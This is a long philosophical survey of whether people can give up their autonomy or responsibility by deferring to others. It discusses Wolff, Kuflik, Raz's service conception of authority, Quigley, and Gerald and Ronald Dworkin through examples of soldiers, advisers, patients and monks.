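The extension therefore casts doubt on Ellerman's rule that a contract is void whenever someone's legal position fails to match their responsibility, but not on what he says about the hired criminal. People who reject the rule can still distinguish the baker from Blackstone's perpetual servant, because the baker can quit. But they are then arguing that control over a person must be revocable, not that it can't be transferred.

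### Wolff's duty to judge for oneself

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in his book *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), agrees that people cannot get rid of responsibility but thinks they can easily get rid of autonomy, by which he means actually making the final decision about what one should do. He argues that people are responsible for their actions because they can choose. Since they can also reason, they have a continuing duty to take responsibility, which means trying to find out what they ought to do. This involves getting information, examining their motives, predicting results and criticising principles. A person who accepts someone else's commands as final has stopped doing all this. Wolff says that such a person has "forfeited" his autonomy, meaning that he has given it up voluntarily, not that he has lost a right through an offence.

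Rousseau claimed that nobody can become a slave, even by choice. Wolff agrees if this means that slaves are still morally responsible for their acts, but he thinks people plainly can put themselves into "a position of servitude and mindless obedience". Ellerman holds that the hired criminal never became a tool. Wolff could reply that the man did stop judging for himself, and that this was a fault in addition to the crime.

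Wolff lets people do as they are told in some cases. Passengers on a sinking ship may follow the captain's directions because everyone else is following them and confusion would do harm. He says they would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and others had followed. They aren't obeying the captain in Wolff's sense, because they don't follow his directions on the grounds that he is the captain. He also lets people learn about their duties from others, but only as one mathematician learns from another, by following an argument and seeing for themselves that it works. They may not accept moral instruction on trust, as they would accept an explorer's account of a country they have never seen.

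His anarchism comes from the same premises. A state claims that its citizens must obey the law because it is the law. If everyone has a duty to make the final decision for themselves, no state can have that authority, except perhaps one in which every law needs the unanimous vote of all citizens.

Wolff says that when he puts himself in a doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and to that extent gives up his autonomy. He calls this reasonable, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do anything else in a world of technical experts. Yet he also says that people must achieve autonomy "wherever and whenever possible", and that American citizens have an obligation to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy. A duty that strict would require patients to study medicine. But if patients are excused because doctors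 know more, citizens who leave interest rates to a central bank may be excused too, and the case for anarchism becomes much weaker. Joseph Raz replies to Wolff in a similar way, arguing that people sometimes act on their own reasons best by following an authority.

People who are responsible for their actions must take care over them, but they don't have to work everything out alone. A mother who gives her son the dose the pharmacist recommended has taken responsibility for him. She would be putting him at risk if she ignored the pharmacist and worked out the dose herself from a chemistry textbook. Wolff admits in his preface that he has "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory", and he doesn't provide enough of that theory to support his argument on this point.

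Wolff has a similar problem with promises. He grants that a promise to obey may create a duty, but says that a person whose only reason to obey is the promise is no longer autonomous. He also imagines a community that votes unanimously for compulsory arbitration of economic disputes. Someone who voted for the scheme and then loses his case must accept the board's decision, "whatever it decides", and Wolff thinks this man keeps his autonomy because the principles came from his own will. But the man couldn't foresee the decision when he voted. Wolff's best defence is that this man, unlike someone who simply promises to obey, had examined the principles the board would apply. Autonomy then depends more on how well a person has checked the arrangement than on who makes the decision.

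### Deferring without giving up review

Arthur Kuflik's *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984) takes a more moderate position. Kuflik allows people to defer to others, but not to give up their standing to review that deference. He later applied this distinction to machines in *Computers in control*. On this view, Wolff's patient gives up nothing important by taking the pills her doctor prescribes. She would do so only if she gave up her standing to ask whether the doctor still deserved her trust.

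Ellerman and Wolff both hold that people stay responsible for what they do under direction, but this premise supports this position better than it supports either of theirs. Suppose Nadia runs a clinic and relies on an engineer to tell her whether the building is safe, because she knows nothing about concrete and would do worse on her own. After three years the engineer starts drinking, and cracks appear in the walls. If she has kept her standing to review his advice, she can ask for a second opinion. If she promised never to question him, keeping the promise means leaving her patients in the building, and she will be responsible for that. His expertise was a fair answer to patients who asked why she trusted him, but her promise doesn't excuse a failure to check, since she could have known when she made it that engineers sometimes go wrong.

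This also explains why consent makes no difference. Nadia can release other people from duties they owe her, but she owes the duty to check to her patients, and she can't release herself from it any more than a debtor can cancel his own debt. In Feinberg's terms, her right to review the engineer's work is mandatory, because she also has a duty to exercise it. This argument doesn't need to show that a transfer of control is impossible. Ellerman's did, and that is hard to show for a carefully drafted contract.

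How much checking the duty requires is less clear, but it presumably depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how quickly. A patient who reconsiders her treatment before every pill gets little benefit from having a doctor, but one who reconsiders it every twenty years isn't really reviewing it. The duty also depends on what the person is able to check. Nadia can't check the engineer's calculations, so she will review his advice by looking for cracks, asking about his record and occasionally paying somebody else to look. If the advice were so technical that she couldn't judge it even from these signs, she would still have the standing to review it but little ability to do so.

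### A soldier who promises to obey every order

Soldiers give up more control over their choices than most people do. According to the caption of a watercolour in Visser's chapter of the American textbook *Military Medical Ethics*, soldiers "set aside their individual autonomy for this period". Suppose a recruit called Erik takes this literally and promises to obey every order for four years.

On Ellerman's argument, part of Erik's promise fails because he cannot make his officers responsible in his place. If he shoots prisoners on their orders, he has murdered them. Whether he should obey an order to dig a trench depends on how much the argument rules out. If employment contracts are void, his enlistment is presumably void too, and he has no contractual duty to dig. If the argument only rules out treating people as things, he must dig, and only the part of the promise that would make him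 an instrument is void.

Wolff would say that the promise can work, and is wrong for that reason. Erik may still do most of what his sergeant says, for the same reason that the passengers follow the captain. But armies want more. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, quoted in a Boston Review essay, wrote that each level of the military must be able to command "instantaneous and loyal obedience". A soldier who works out what he ought to do before every advance can't provide that. Wolff could reply that Erik should decide beforehand that prompt obedience is usually best in battle, and watch for exceptions, but this would bring Wolff's position very close to Kuflik's.

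Under Kuflik's position, Erik may defer to his officers about when to advance and which hill to take, but he may not promise to obey every order. The American enlistment oath contains a limit of this kind. Recruits swear to obey orders "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", so an ordinary American soldier has not made the promise Erik has.

Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* gives two reasons to doubt that Erik's promise binds him to carry out a wrongful order. The first is that promising to kill Sam lends no moral support to killing him. If it did, anyone who wanted Sam dead could get some moral support for the murder just by promising someone to do it. The second is that recruits can't foresee the orders they will get, so their promise is never well enough informed to cover all of them. The first argument is stronger, because people often bind themselves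 to things they can't foresee. Someone who marries "in sickness and in health" doesn't know which illnesses are coming. But the first argument applies only to acts that would be wrong without the promise.

Killing in war is harder to judge than killing Sam. *Immoral Military Service* describes an American lieutenant who studies the official reasons for invading Iraq in 2003 and becomes convinced that the invasion is unjust. He then gets orders to lead an infantry platoon in it. When he accepted his commission, he promised to obey such orders even if he conscientiously objected to them. If the killing is simply wrong, the argument about Sam implies that his promise gives him no reason to obey.

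Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, argues that a soldier can be morally obliged to obey ordinary orders, including orders to kill, even when the war is unjust. This obligation holds only under demanding background conditions, some of them democratic, which Estlund thinks declarations of war have often failed to meet. If he is right, the argument about Sam is incomplete. A private promise can't make a killing right, but a fair public procedure might change what a soldier ought to do, much as a prison guard may have to keep a prisoner locked up after a fair trial even if the guard thinks the jury was wrong.

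Wolff has to reject this, since the lieutenant would be accepting someone else's decision as final on a question of life and death. Kuflik's position is compatible with it. The lieutenant is responsible for what he does if the conditions don't hold. He might properly defer to his country's decision to go to war, but he would still have to consider whether his country had made that decision in a way that deserved his obedience.

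### Choices that affect only oneself

Nadia has to answer to her patients, and the lieutenant to the people he might kill. Suppose Lena lives alone, has no dependants, and promises her brother that for the rest of her life she will eat, wear and read whatever he picks. He picks sensibly, and nobody else is worse off. It is hard to see whom she would wrong by never reviewing his choices. The argument that worked for Nadia depended on people who could fairly demand an explanation, and nobody can fairly demand one from Lena.

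Wolff's duty seems to reach further, because he bases it on the capacity to reason rather than on other people's claims. But it is a duty to find out what one ought to do, and there is usually no jumper that one morally ought to choose. To criticise Lena on these grounds, he would have to say that she owes it to herself to choose her own clothes. A familiar puzzle about duties to oneself is that the person who owes such a duty also seems able to release herself from it, and perhaps Lena did so when she made the promise.

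Varelius (2006), in *The value of autonomy in medical ethics*, argues that patients' autonomy is valuable only as a means to their wellbeing. He therefore rejects, for medicine, one way of avoiding the puzzle, which is to say that making one's own choices is valuable in itself, whatever comes of them. Under the heading *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others*, he imagines a woman who has ruined her life through her own autonomous choices. When a friend asks whether she can find nothing of value in it, she replies that she can at least be proud of having brought about the disaster herself. Varelius thinks nobody could take this reply seriously, although it would be reasonable if autonomy had value apart from wellbeing.

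The example proves less than he thinks. It shows that having made one's own choices is little comfort in a ruined life, but that would also be true if autonomy had some value in itself and misery mattered much more. A better comparison is with an equally miserable woman whose guardian made all her decisions. Many people would say that this second woman has an extra complaint. If so, having someone else run one's life is bad apart from the results. But perhaps her complaint is only that nobody asked her. That complaint would be much weaker if she had begged the guardian to take over, and Lena did ask her brother to choose.

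The scope of Lena's promise matters more than whether it is permanent. If she had promised to obey her brother in everything, as Ana's contract of obedience requires, he could tell her to evict a tenant or lie to a court. Even if he never gave such an order, she would have given up her standing to refuse and would owe an explanation to the people she might hurt. A promise only about food, clothes and books carries no such risk. Anyone who thinks she still shouldn't make it has to explain what Lena herself would lose.

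## Joseph Raz on self-authorship and following an authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that being part author of one's own life is valuable in itself. Lena might lose that authorship by letting her brother pick her food, clothes and books. The same book contains Raz's theory of authority, according to which people often do better by letting somebody else decide for them.

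Raz usually used "autonomy" to mean actually governing one's own life, and he judged it over a whole life rather than at a single moment. He thought the capacity for autonomy was valuable only because exercising that capacity is valuable.

### What it takes to be the author of a life

*Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) sets out Raz's ideal of self-authorship and its conditions. Raz wrote that an autonomous life is marked partly "by what it might have been" and by how it came to be what it is. If one teacher chose teaching over farming and an official assigned another to her school, only the first is the author of that part of her life, even if their careers are identical. Self-authorship requires successive decisions, not just one large one at the start.

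To be autonomous, a person must be able to reason, plan and be aware of themselves to some degree, and must have an adequate range of options. Raz imagined two people who are not autonomous, a man in a pit who has only trivial choices and a hounded woman who can think only about how to stay alive. People need small choices, such as when to comb their hair, as well as choices with lasting effects, such as which career to follow. Their options must be varied enough to let them use the abilities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving around and imagining things. The need to protect the life they already have must not dominate their choices. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist's options are inadequate, even if he could live well without the piano.

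The remaining condition is independence from coercion and manipulation. A landslide and a kidnapper might leave a hiker with the same options, but only the kidnapper subjects her will to his. Manipulation can violate someone's autonomy without removing any options.

Lena still has her work, her friends and her choice of where to live, and her brother neither threatens nor tricks her. On Raz's account, she remains the author of most of her life. She has given up many small choices and a larger one, since what a person reads for forty years affects what else they come to want. She would lose far more if her brother also chose her job.

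### A value without a right

Burra reports that Raz denied that there is a right to personal autonomy. The denial fits his theory of rights, which holds that people have a right only when some interest of theirs is enough to put others under a duty. Autonomy depends on things that no individual can supply, such as the social institutions that make it possible to be an architect or a spouse. One person's interest could hardly oblige a whole society to maintain them all.

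If Raz is correct that autonomy isn't a right, then it can't be an inalienable right. Anyone who wants to use his work to show that people cannot give up their autonomy needs an argument that doesn't depend on a right to it.

The value of self-authorship supports a strong presumption against giving up control over one's choices, but it does not make that control inalienable, because other values can outweigh it. A woman who gives up ten years of her own plans to nurse her father, for example, may be choosing well.

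Other people's duties are a better starting point. Raz thought that governments have duties to protect and promote the conditions of autonomy, which go well beyond leaving people alone. When a duty is owed to Ana as her right, she can usually waive it. If the state's duty to keep options open doesn't rest on a right of hers, she may be unable to release the state from it by signing a contract of obedience. Raz doesn't draw this conclusion in the passages Burra discusses, and one weakness is that the duty exists partly for Ana's benefit, so the fact that she doesn't want the benefit might still count against the duty.

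Raz came closest to saying that autonomy is inalienable in a 1979 essay, where he wrote that "reason never justifies abandoning one's autonomy" (quoted in Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). He was using "autonomy" in another sense here, to mean a person's "right and duty" to act on their own judgement of what they ought to do, all things considered. He added in a footnote that this was a principle of rationality and not really a moral one. Kirby points out that Raz never defended the principle and apparently never repeated it.

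A person can obey someone else without breaking the principle. A sailor who concludes, after considering everything, that she should do whatever the captain orders is acting on her own judgement when she obeys. She breaks the principle only if she goes on obeying after concluding, all things considered, that she shouldn't. If Ana changed her mind, her contract of obedience would require her to break the principle in this way.

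### A freely chosen life of servitude

We have to reconstruct what Raz's account implies about someone who freely chooses to be a servant for life. The choice itself can meet all of Raz's conditions. If a man is competent, has several good careers open to him, and nobody has threatened or deceived him, he is the author of his decision to become a servant.

But Raz assessed lives, and the life that follows is unlikely to be autonomous. If the master is cruel, the servant will spend his days trying to avoid harm, like the hounded woman. If the master lets him choose only what to have for supper, he is like the man in the pit. A generous master might let him pick his trade and his friends, which would give him adequate options for now. But if the servant stays only because the master would have him brought back, he lacks independence, because his will is subject to the master's. A monk who obeys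 his abbot all day but could leave is better placed, because staying each year can be a new decision of his own.

Tomas's ten-year contract is harder to condemn on this view, because his life as a whole might be more his own work than if he had stayed on his plot. Raz also accepted that coercion may sometimes be justified because it promotes a person's autonomy. That could support either the contract or a law that lets Tomas quit, depending on whether the company could train him without the power to stop him leaving.

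Raz also made two claims that would help a state justify refusing to enforce slavery contracts. He held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good, and that lacking bad options doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy in a way that matters. If lifelong servitude is a worthless way to live, the would-be servant loses nothing important when the law refuses to uphold the sale. But this argument wouldn't settle the case of the father who sells himself to buy his child's cure, because saving the child is plainly good.

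David Enoch, in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025), considers both claims too strong. One case that supports him is an accountant who could steal from a client but doesn't. If she had never had access to the money, her honesty would have been less her own achievement, so having the bad option seems to have made her more the author of her honest life.

Raz died in May 2022, according to Finnis's British Academy memoir, *Joseph Raz*, so any reply has to come from his earlier work. He could say that the accountant has plenty of other chances to be honest, and that nobody needs to keep temptations around for her sake. He could also explain that forcing people away from bad choices, even worthless ones, is often wrong because coercion can insult them by treating them as unable to run their own lives, however little they lose by it. But this explains only what is wrong with coercion. If the accountant's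 access to the money really added something to her life, Enoch is right that bad options can matter, and a ban on self-sale then takes away something of value even when the servant would have been miserable.

### How one person can have authority over another

In his 2006 article *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked how people could ever be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. The philosopher David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, summarizes Raz as answering that people may be more likely to do what they already ought to do if they let another person decide. Raz called this the service conception, because it justifies authorities by the service they provide to the people under them.

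Raz's dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members want the club to run well and, one may suppose, don't want anyone to get hurt, though a few have children who love slides. The board may also consider its own administrative needs, but it must act mainly on the members' reasons. It would violate the thesis if it banned slides because the chairman disliked one of the families.

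Once the board has weighed the reasons, its decision is meant to replace them. Raz called such a decision a pre-emptive reason. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz as saying that it is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but should replace some of them. A member who treated the ban as one more consideration, alongside the danger of slides, would count the danger twice, since the board has already counted it. Members may still think and argue about the reasons the board considered, but they shouldn't act on them against the ban. The board's rule settles only what members may float in the marina and doesn't affect reasons outside its jurisdiction, even minor ones.

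None of this shows that the board has any authority. Raz's proposed test for authority is the normal justification thesis, which Quigley (2023) quotes in full in *Against Deference to Authority*. Roughly, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Authority can therefore vary by person and by subject. Raz's example was a pharmacologist, who may know more about the safety of a drug than the officials who banned it. If she does, the law lacks authority over her on that question, although it may well have authority over her on the safety of bridges.

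In the 2006 article, Raz paired this test with the independence condition, which is met only if it is better to act on the right reasons in the matter than to decide for oneself. This condition connects his theory of authority to his ideal of self-authorship. If getting the right answer were all that counted, a good enough matchmaker could have authority over whom Lena marries. Under the independence condition, she can say that this decision should be hers even if she would make it less well.

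To meet these conditions, Ana's master would need to be a better judge than she is of every matter in her life, and none of those matters could be one that it's important for her to decide herself. Probably nobody could meet the first requirement, and the second can't be met in any life that has room for self-authorship. According to Kirby, Raz thought that consent cannot generally justify an authority that fails the other tests, though it may tip the balance in marginal cases. So although Raz recognised no right to autonomy, his theory implies that Ana's contract of obedience cannot give anyone legitimate authority over everything she does. Her promise might still bind her in some other way, since Raz valued promises for the control they give people over their lives.

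### Why Ana should not correct her adviser

Raz thought that an authority's decision should replace a person's own reasons, and that deferring to an expert's judgement works in the same way, even though an adviser gives no orders. This may seem excessive, because Ana could give her financial adviser's opinion a lot of weight and still overrule him when she disagrees.

Suppose the adviser makes 100 recommendations, each between two options, and picks the better option 92 times. Ana overrides him 20 times. She corrects his mistake in 5 of these cases, but in the other 15 he was right and she picks the worse option. She therefore makes 92 + 5 − 15 = 82 good choices, ten fewer than if she had always followed him.

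If those 20 are all the cases in which the two disagree, Ana took her adviser's recommendation only when she already agreed with it, so she would have scored 82 without him. To benefit from his expertise, she has to follow him in at least some of the cases where she thinks he is wrong.

Raz considered a compromise in which a person treats an authority's reasons as, say, 20 per cent stronger than they seem. Ana would then override her adviser only when she felt fairly sure. He objected that this improves her results in the cases where she now gives way, but leaves her as unreliable as before in the cases where she still overrides the adviser. Suppose she feels sure 8 times and is right in 3 of them. She then gets 90, which is better than 82 but worse than 92. With two options, overriding helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

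| What Ana does | Errors corrected | Good choices spoiled | Good choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 5 | 15 | 82 |
| Overrides only when she feels sure | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| Overrides only two obvious slips | 2 | 0 | 94 |

The last row is an exception that Raz allowed. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If the adviser tells Ana to buy a fund that closed last month, the mistake is clear because she can see it without redoing his analysis. If the adviser misjudges interest rates and costs her half her savings, the mistake is large, but she could have found it only by doing his job better than he did. If she had to avoid following large mistakes, she would need to check all his advice again. She can safely make an exception for clear mistakes, because spotting them doesn't depend on the kind of judgement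 he is better at.

The figures also give every choice equal weight. If the 5 errors Ana corrects would have cost her £10,000 each, and the 15 good choices she spoils cost her £1,000 each, she is £35,000 better off for overriding him. This would be consistent with Raz's view, since it would suggest that Ana is the better judge of large investments and that the adviser should have authority only over small ones. But she would need some way to know this before seeing the results.

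### Mistakes that are neither obvious nor hidden

Quigley accepts that people can't deliberate about everything, and that they can disobey an obviously mistaken order without much thought. He objects that Raz ignores the cases in between, where an order looks suspicious and a person would have to think to find out whether it is wrong.

In one of Quigley's examples, a government has banned travel between districts during a pandemic. The policy is sensible, and waivers are slow. A woman lives beside a district boundary, and someone she loves is ill and without proper care a few streets away on the other side. She is no expert on epidemics and wouldn't do better by second-guessing travel bans in general. Yet it seems plain that she should go. If the sick person lived several hours away and she had to stop at petrol stations and a hotel, the answer would be less obvious and she ought to think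 it over. According to Quigley, Raz's theory implies that the ban has already replaced the reasons she would need to weigh.

A real example comes from early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised the general public not to wear masks, while asking that masks be kept for medical workers. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical training, pointed out in the *New York Times* that the advice was inconsistent. The agency changed it in April. Quigley thinks that someone with a weak immune system would have done better then to reason for herself, even though the agency knew far more about disease than she did.

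Quigley has found a gap in the override calculation, which assumes that Ana can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 cases she knows something her adviser doesn't, such as that her employer is about to close, and that she is right in 3 of them. If she overrides him only in those 4, she gets 92 + 3 − 1 = 94, even if none of his 3 mistakes is obvious.

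Raz replied that additional information of this kind may show that the authority isn't better than the person in some areas, and so lacks authority over her there. Ana's adviser would then have authority over her investments except where her job is involved. Quigley answers that nobody can list such exceptions beforehand, because people come across relevant facts by accident. To find out whether an order falls within an authority's domain, they may have to weigh the reasons that the order was supposed to replace. Raz can't dismiss this problem, because he insisted that people must be able to know who has authority over them.

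Quigley would replace pre-emptive reasons with habits of obedience. A commuter drives the same way to work every morning without thinking about it, but if she sees roadworks ahead she considers other routes. Similarly, a citizen of a decent state can obey the law by habit until something unusual makes her stop and think, and then she can consider any reason. She may still decide to obey because she doesn't know enough or isn't confident enough to disobey. Quigley suggests that someone might require 75 per cent confidence, say, before disobeying, to allow for bias.

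This handles the travel ban well, but whether it works depends on what interrupts the habit. If Ana stops to think whenever she disagrees with her adviser, and then acts on her own view, she is back to 82. She needs to train herself to respond instead to signs such as a contradiction in his advice or a fact he hasn't heard about. She also needs to know how far to trust her own confidence, because in the third row of the table she was wrong in 5 of the 8 cases where she felt sure. Quigley's habits may suit people who are good at this, while others may be better off with Raz's stricter rule.

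Neither view allows Ana to promise never to reconsider. Kuflik asks people to keep reviewing whether an expert still deserves their trust. If Quigley is right, they also need to be ready to question a single piece of advice from an expert who still deserves it.

### Whether following an authority costs any autonomy

Raz argued against Wolff's view that nobody can accept another's commands as binding and remain autonomous. He wrote in 2006 that when people follow an authority, their "ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because they use their own judgement to recognise that authority. He compared this to taking advice or using a technical device. Elsewhere he called the idea that autonomy means deciding every issue on its merits a misconception, and said anarchists had given no argument for it.

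Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz's theory succeeds, it doesn't remove the conflict between authority and autonomy. One aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Ana, for example, uses her judgement to choose the adviser and in return stops acting on her judgement about funds, which is a loss even if the exchange is a good one.

Raz could deny that Ana has given up any autonomy in the sense of his 1979 principle. She still acts on her own judgement of what she should do, all things considered, and she has concluded that she should follow the adviser. If autonomy means only this, the conflict disappears. But self-authorship is different, and Raz's own independence condition supports Gur on this point. If people never lost anything by leaving a decision to others, there would be no need to ask, when applying this condition, whether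 deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Ana may lose almost nothing, because she doesn't want to express herself through her choice of index funds.

Kirby sees a further problem about self-reliance in Raz's reply to the anarchist, which works only if the person under an authority believes, on good grounds, that it is legitimate. Parts of Raz's work suggest that he required this belief. But he also thought that a government with true views about what is good could have authority over citizens with false ones, who may not believe that it meets his conditions. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose. If he drops the requirement, someone could have authority over Ana even though she never judged that he should. A defender of inalienable autonomy therefore has good reason to keep the requirement, even though Raz's government would then have authority over fewer people.

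### Which decisions a person should keep

The independence condition protects people's most personal decisions only if they can tell which decisions it covers. In Placani's yacht club example, a member who doesn't care about inflatable slides can leave the rule about them to the board. But if having a say in the rule is an important exercise of her autonomy, the condition may not be met. A decision's importance alone is a poor guide to whether the condition covers it, because no patient wants to decide where a surgeon cuts, even though cutting in the right place is very important.

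Some philosophers argue that people value autonomy for its own sake, because they won't let others choose their spouse or career even when they believe the others would choose better. Varelius, who thinks autonomy matters only as a means to wellbeing, doubts both the observation and the conclusion. He imagines a woman who has failed to find a suitable partner or job and who knows of studies showing that people are more satisfied with marriages and jobs chosen by experts. He thinks she would gladly let the experts choose. Another woman, who is happy with her fiancé and her work, would probably refuse, but this might be because she is already attached to them or because she doubts that strangers know her well enough. Varelius says his own reluctance comes from this kind of doubt.

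If he is right about every such case, people have reason to keep exactly the decisions they make better than anyone else. The normal justification thesis already lets them keep those, so the independence condition would add nothing, and a good enough matchmaker would have authority over marriages.

One way to test this is to imagine a matchmaker who is never wrong about which marriages will be happy, and a woman who isn't yet attached to anyone. She may still want to choose, partly because her husband will want to have been chosen by her. Varelius could say that this matters only because it makes for a happier marriage. If so, the matchmaker would sometimes advise her to choose for herself. In those cases, Varelius and Raz would agree that the choice should be hers and differ only about why.

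Raz also had a deeper reason for thinking that experts can't make some choices for people. He held that people partly create what is valuable for them by committing to projects and relationships. If a student is equally suited to medicine and music, there may be no fact about which would be better for her until she has chosen. After ten years as a violinist she will have reasons to practise that she wouldn't have had as a doctor, but an expert can't help her follow those reasons before they exist. An expert's authority over such a choice would fail the normal justification thesis, so she can keep the choice without appealing to the independence condition.

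The independence condition then covers only the cases in which somebody else knows the better answer but it matters more that the person decides. Voting may be one of them. A panel of economists might pick a better finance minister than Ana would, but in many countries voting has come to express a person's standing as someone who governs herself. Raz accepted that the symbolic importance of the right to vote can vary between countries. If so, which decisions a person should keep depends partly on where they live.

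Placani doubts that people can always make the comparison. A throat cancer patient's surgeon may be more likely than he is to pick the treatment that will serve him best, but he may also care a great deal about deciding for himself whether to risk his voice. There may be no common scale for weighing a better decision against one he makes himself. If there isn't, he can't tell whether the independence condition is met, and so can't tell whether the surgeon has authority over him.

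Placani presents this as a problem for Raz, and it is one if many important matters turn out this way. But Raz held that someone has authority only if people can know that it is legitimate. The patient may therefore give the surgeon's opinion great weight and still decide for himself. Similarly, Ana has good reason to let her adviser choose between two pension funds. She has no comparable reason to let his judgement replace hers if he tells her to work until she is 67 instead of retiring at 60 to build a boat, though he may be right that she would be richer and even happier.

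## Gerald Dworkin and Ronald Dworkin on choosing to be led

Suppose Ana does let her adviser decide when she retires. She has thought about it for months and concluded that she is happier when somebody sensible makes the large decisions. On Gerald Dworkin's theory, she may be fully autonomous even though she is led, because autonomy depends on how she came to be led. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher and no relation, thought that people can't hand responsibility for their own lives to anyone else, though they may sometimes meet it by following somebody.

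### The capacity to step back from one's desires

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and then either identify with them or change them in the light of one's second-order desires. A smoker's desire to smoke is a first-order desire, and her wish that she didn't have it is a second-order one. By exercising their autonomy, he wrote in a passage quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), people "define their nature, give meaning and coherence to their lives".

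Gerald Dworkin's earlier view was stricter. *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) required people actually to identify with the influences that move them. It also required "procedural independence", which means that the identification doesn't count if something like hypnosis or manipulation produced it. He later dropped the demand for actual identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* attributes this partly to objections about what identifying with a desire involves. If it means approving of the desire, hardly anyone meets the requirement, yet a man may regret his ambition and still be running his own life when he acts on it.

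Vice reports two further reasons for the change. Gerald Dworkin wanted to assess a person over long stretches of life, but people may accept a desire one day and reject it the next. He also thought brainwashing is objectionable because it damages the ability to accept or reject one's motives, whichever motives the victim ends up with. The change also avoided a problem with the stricter view, on which a servant who hated serving could have become autonomous just by learning to like it.

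Vice thinks he went too far, because a person might have this capacity but never use it, or use it but be unable to act on the result. Her example is Isabel Archer, from Henry James's novel *The Portrait of a Lady*. Isabel is clever, rich and well-meaning, but other people stop her from directing her own life. If autonomy is only a capacity, then Isabel has it, and autonomy looks less valuable than most people think.

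### Why a follower can be autonomous

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy is content-neutral, so he accepted that an autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, a leader or a follower. On his account, nothing in the idea of autonomy stops someone from saying, "My autonomy consists in being a slave." He had a good reason for allowing this. If autonomy required people to decide everything independently of others, it would conflict with loyalty, commitment and love, and it would be hard to see why anyone should want it.

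A similar view appears in medical ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress accept in their standard textbook that patients can autonomously choose to be guided by religious or community norms. A doctor must respect that choice because "autonomous choice is a right, not a duty of patients".

This makes it hard to call autonomy inalienable in any sense that would restrict what people do. If Ana signs her contract of obedience tonight, she will still have the same powers of reflection tomorrow. She will have kept her autonomy in Gerald Dworkin's sense, so a rule against giving it up wouldn't forbid the contract. The rule would forbid a lobotomy, and perhaps joining a sect that drugs its members. But hardly any of the arrangements that worry believers in inalienable autonomy damage people's ability to reflect.

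A defender of inalienability could use a definition suggested by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, on which autonomous people can also act on the desires they endorse after reflection. Ana can't do that if she comes to hate her servitude and her master has her brought back. A content-neutral theorist can therefore object to an irrevocable contract without objecting to obedience. But this shows only that Ana risks losing part of her autonomy, not that she has no right to take the risk, since she may have reflected on it very carefully. Gerald Dworkin's own argument against enforcing slavery contracts appealed to future liberty, and his later theory of autonomy doesn't supply a replacement for it.

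### Ronald Dworkin on responsibility for one's own life

In *Is Democracy Possible Here?* (2006), Ronald Dworkin proposed two principles that he thought Americans on both sides of politics could share. The first is that every human life has objective value, so it matters whether any given life succeeds or fails. The second is that each person has a special responsibility for making a success of their own life, which includes judging what success would be. Nobody else may dictate that judgement. A person may defer to a religious tradition, a sacred text or a secular teacher, but, Dworkin wrote, "that deference must be his own decision". It must also reflect the person's deeper judgement about how to meet this responsibility.

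Ronald Dworkin developed the principles of self-respect and authenticity in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). In his account, people respect themselves by treating the success of their own lives as important, and live authentically by working out for themselves what success means and living accordingly. He thought nobody could do this free of influence, since parents, friends and books all shape what people value, but he ruled out letting somebody else's judgement about how to live replace one's own.

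Beauchamp and Childress think a patient who doesn't want to choose has declined to use a right, while Ronald Dworkin thinks people who never ask how they should live have neglected a responsibility. In Feinberg's terms, his view would make the right to judge how to live mandatory. A defender of inalienable autonomy needs that kind of right, but this one allows far more deference than Wolff did, because the person doesn't have to work out each answer.

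Parents can pass on responsibility for whether their child's life goes well by putting the child up for adoption, so one might ask why people can't pass on this responsibility for their own lives. Ronald Dworkin's answer would draw on his view that living well is a kind of performance, judged by how well a person meets the challenge of having a life to lead. Nobody can meet that challenge for someone else. A mountaineer who follows a guide to the summit has climbed the mountain, but someone who goes up in a helicopter hasn't, even though the view is the same.

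Ronald Dworkin says that a life of deference can be a person's own, but his principle leaves unclear how much that person must still do for themselves. In the climbing comparison, a guide may choose the route, set the pace and decide when to turn back. But at some point, perhaps when the guide starts carrying the client, the climb stops being the client's.

### One decision or many

Suppose Marek enters a monastery at 24, after two years of thought, and promises to obey the abbot for the rest of his life. The decision was his own. If one such decision is enough to satisfy Ronald Dworkin's principle, Marek's obedience at 50 satisfies it, whatever he thinks by then.

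That can't be right if the responsibility lasts a lifetime. A pension trustee who carefully chose a fund manager thirty years ago and never looked at the results made his own decision, but he hasn't done his job. Similarly, Marek's decision at 24 may explain why he obeys at 50, but under this principle it can justify his obedience only if he still thinks obeying is how he ought to live.

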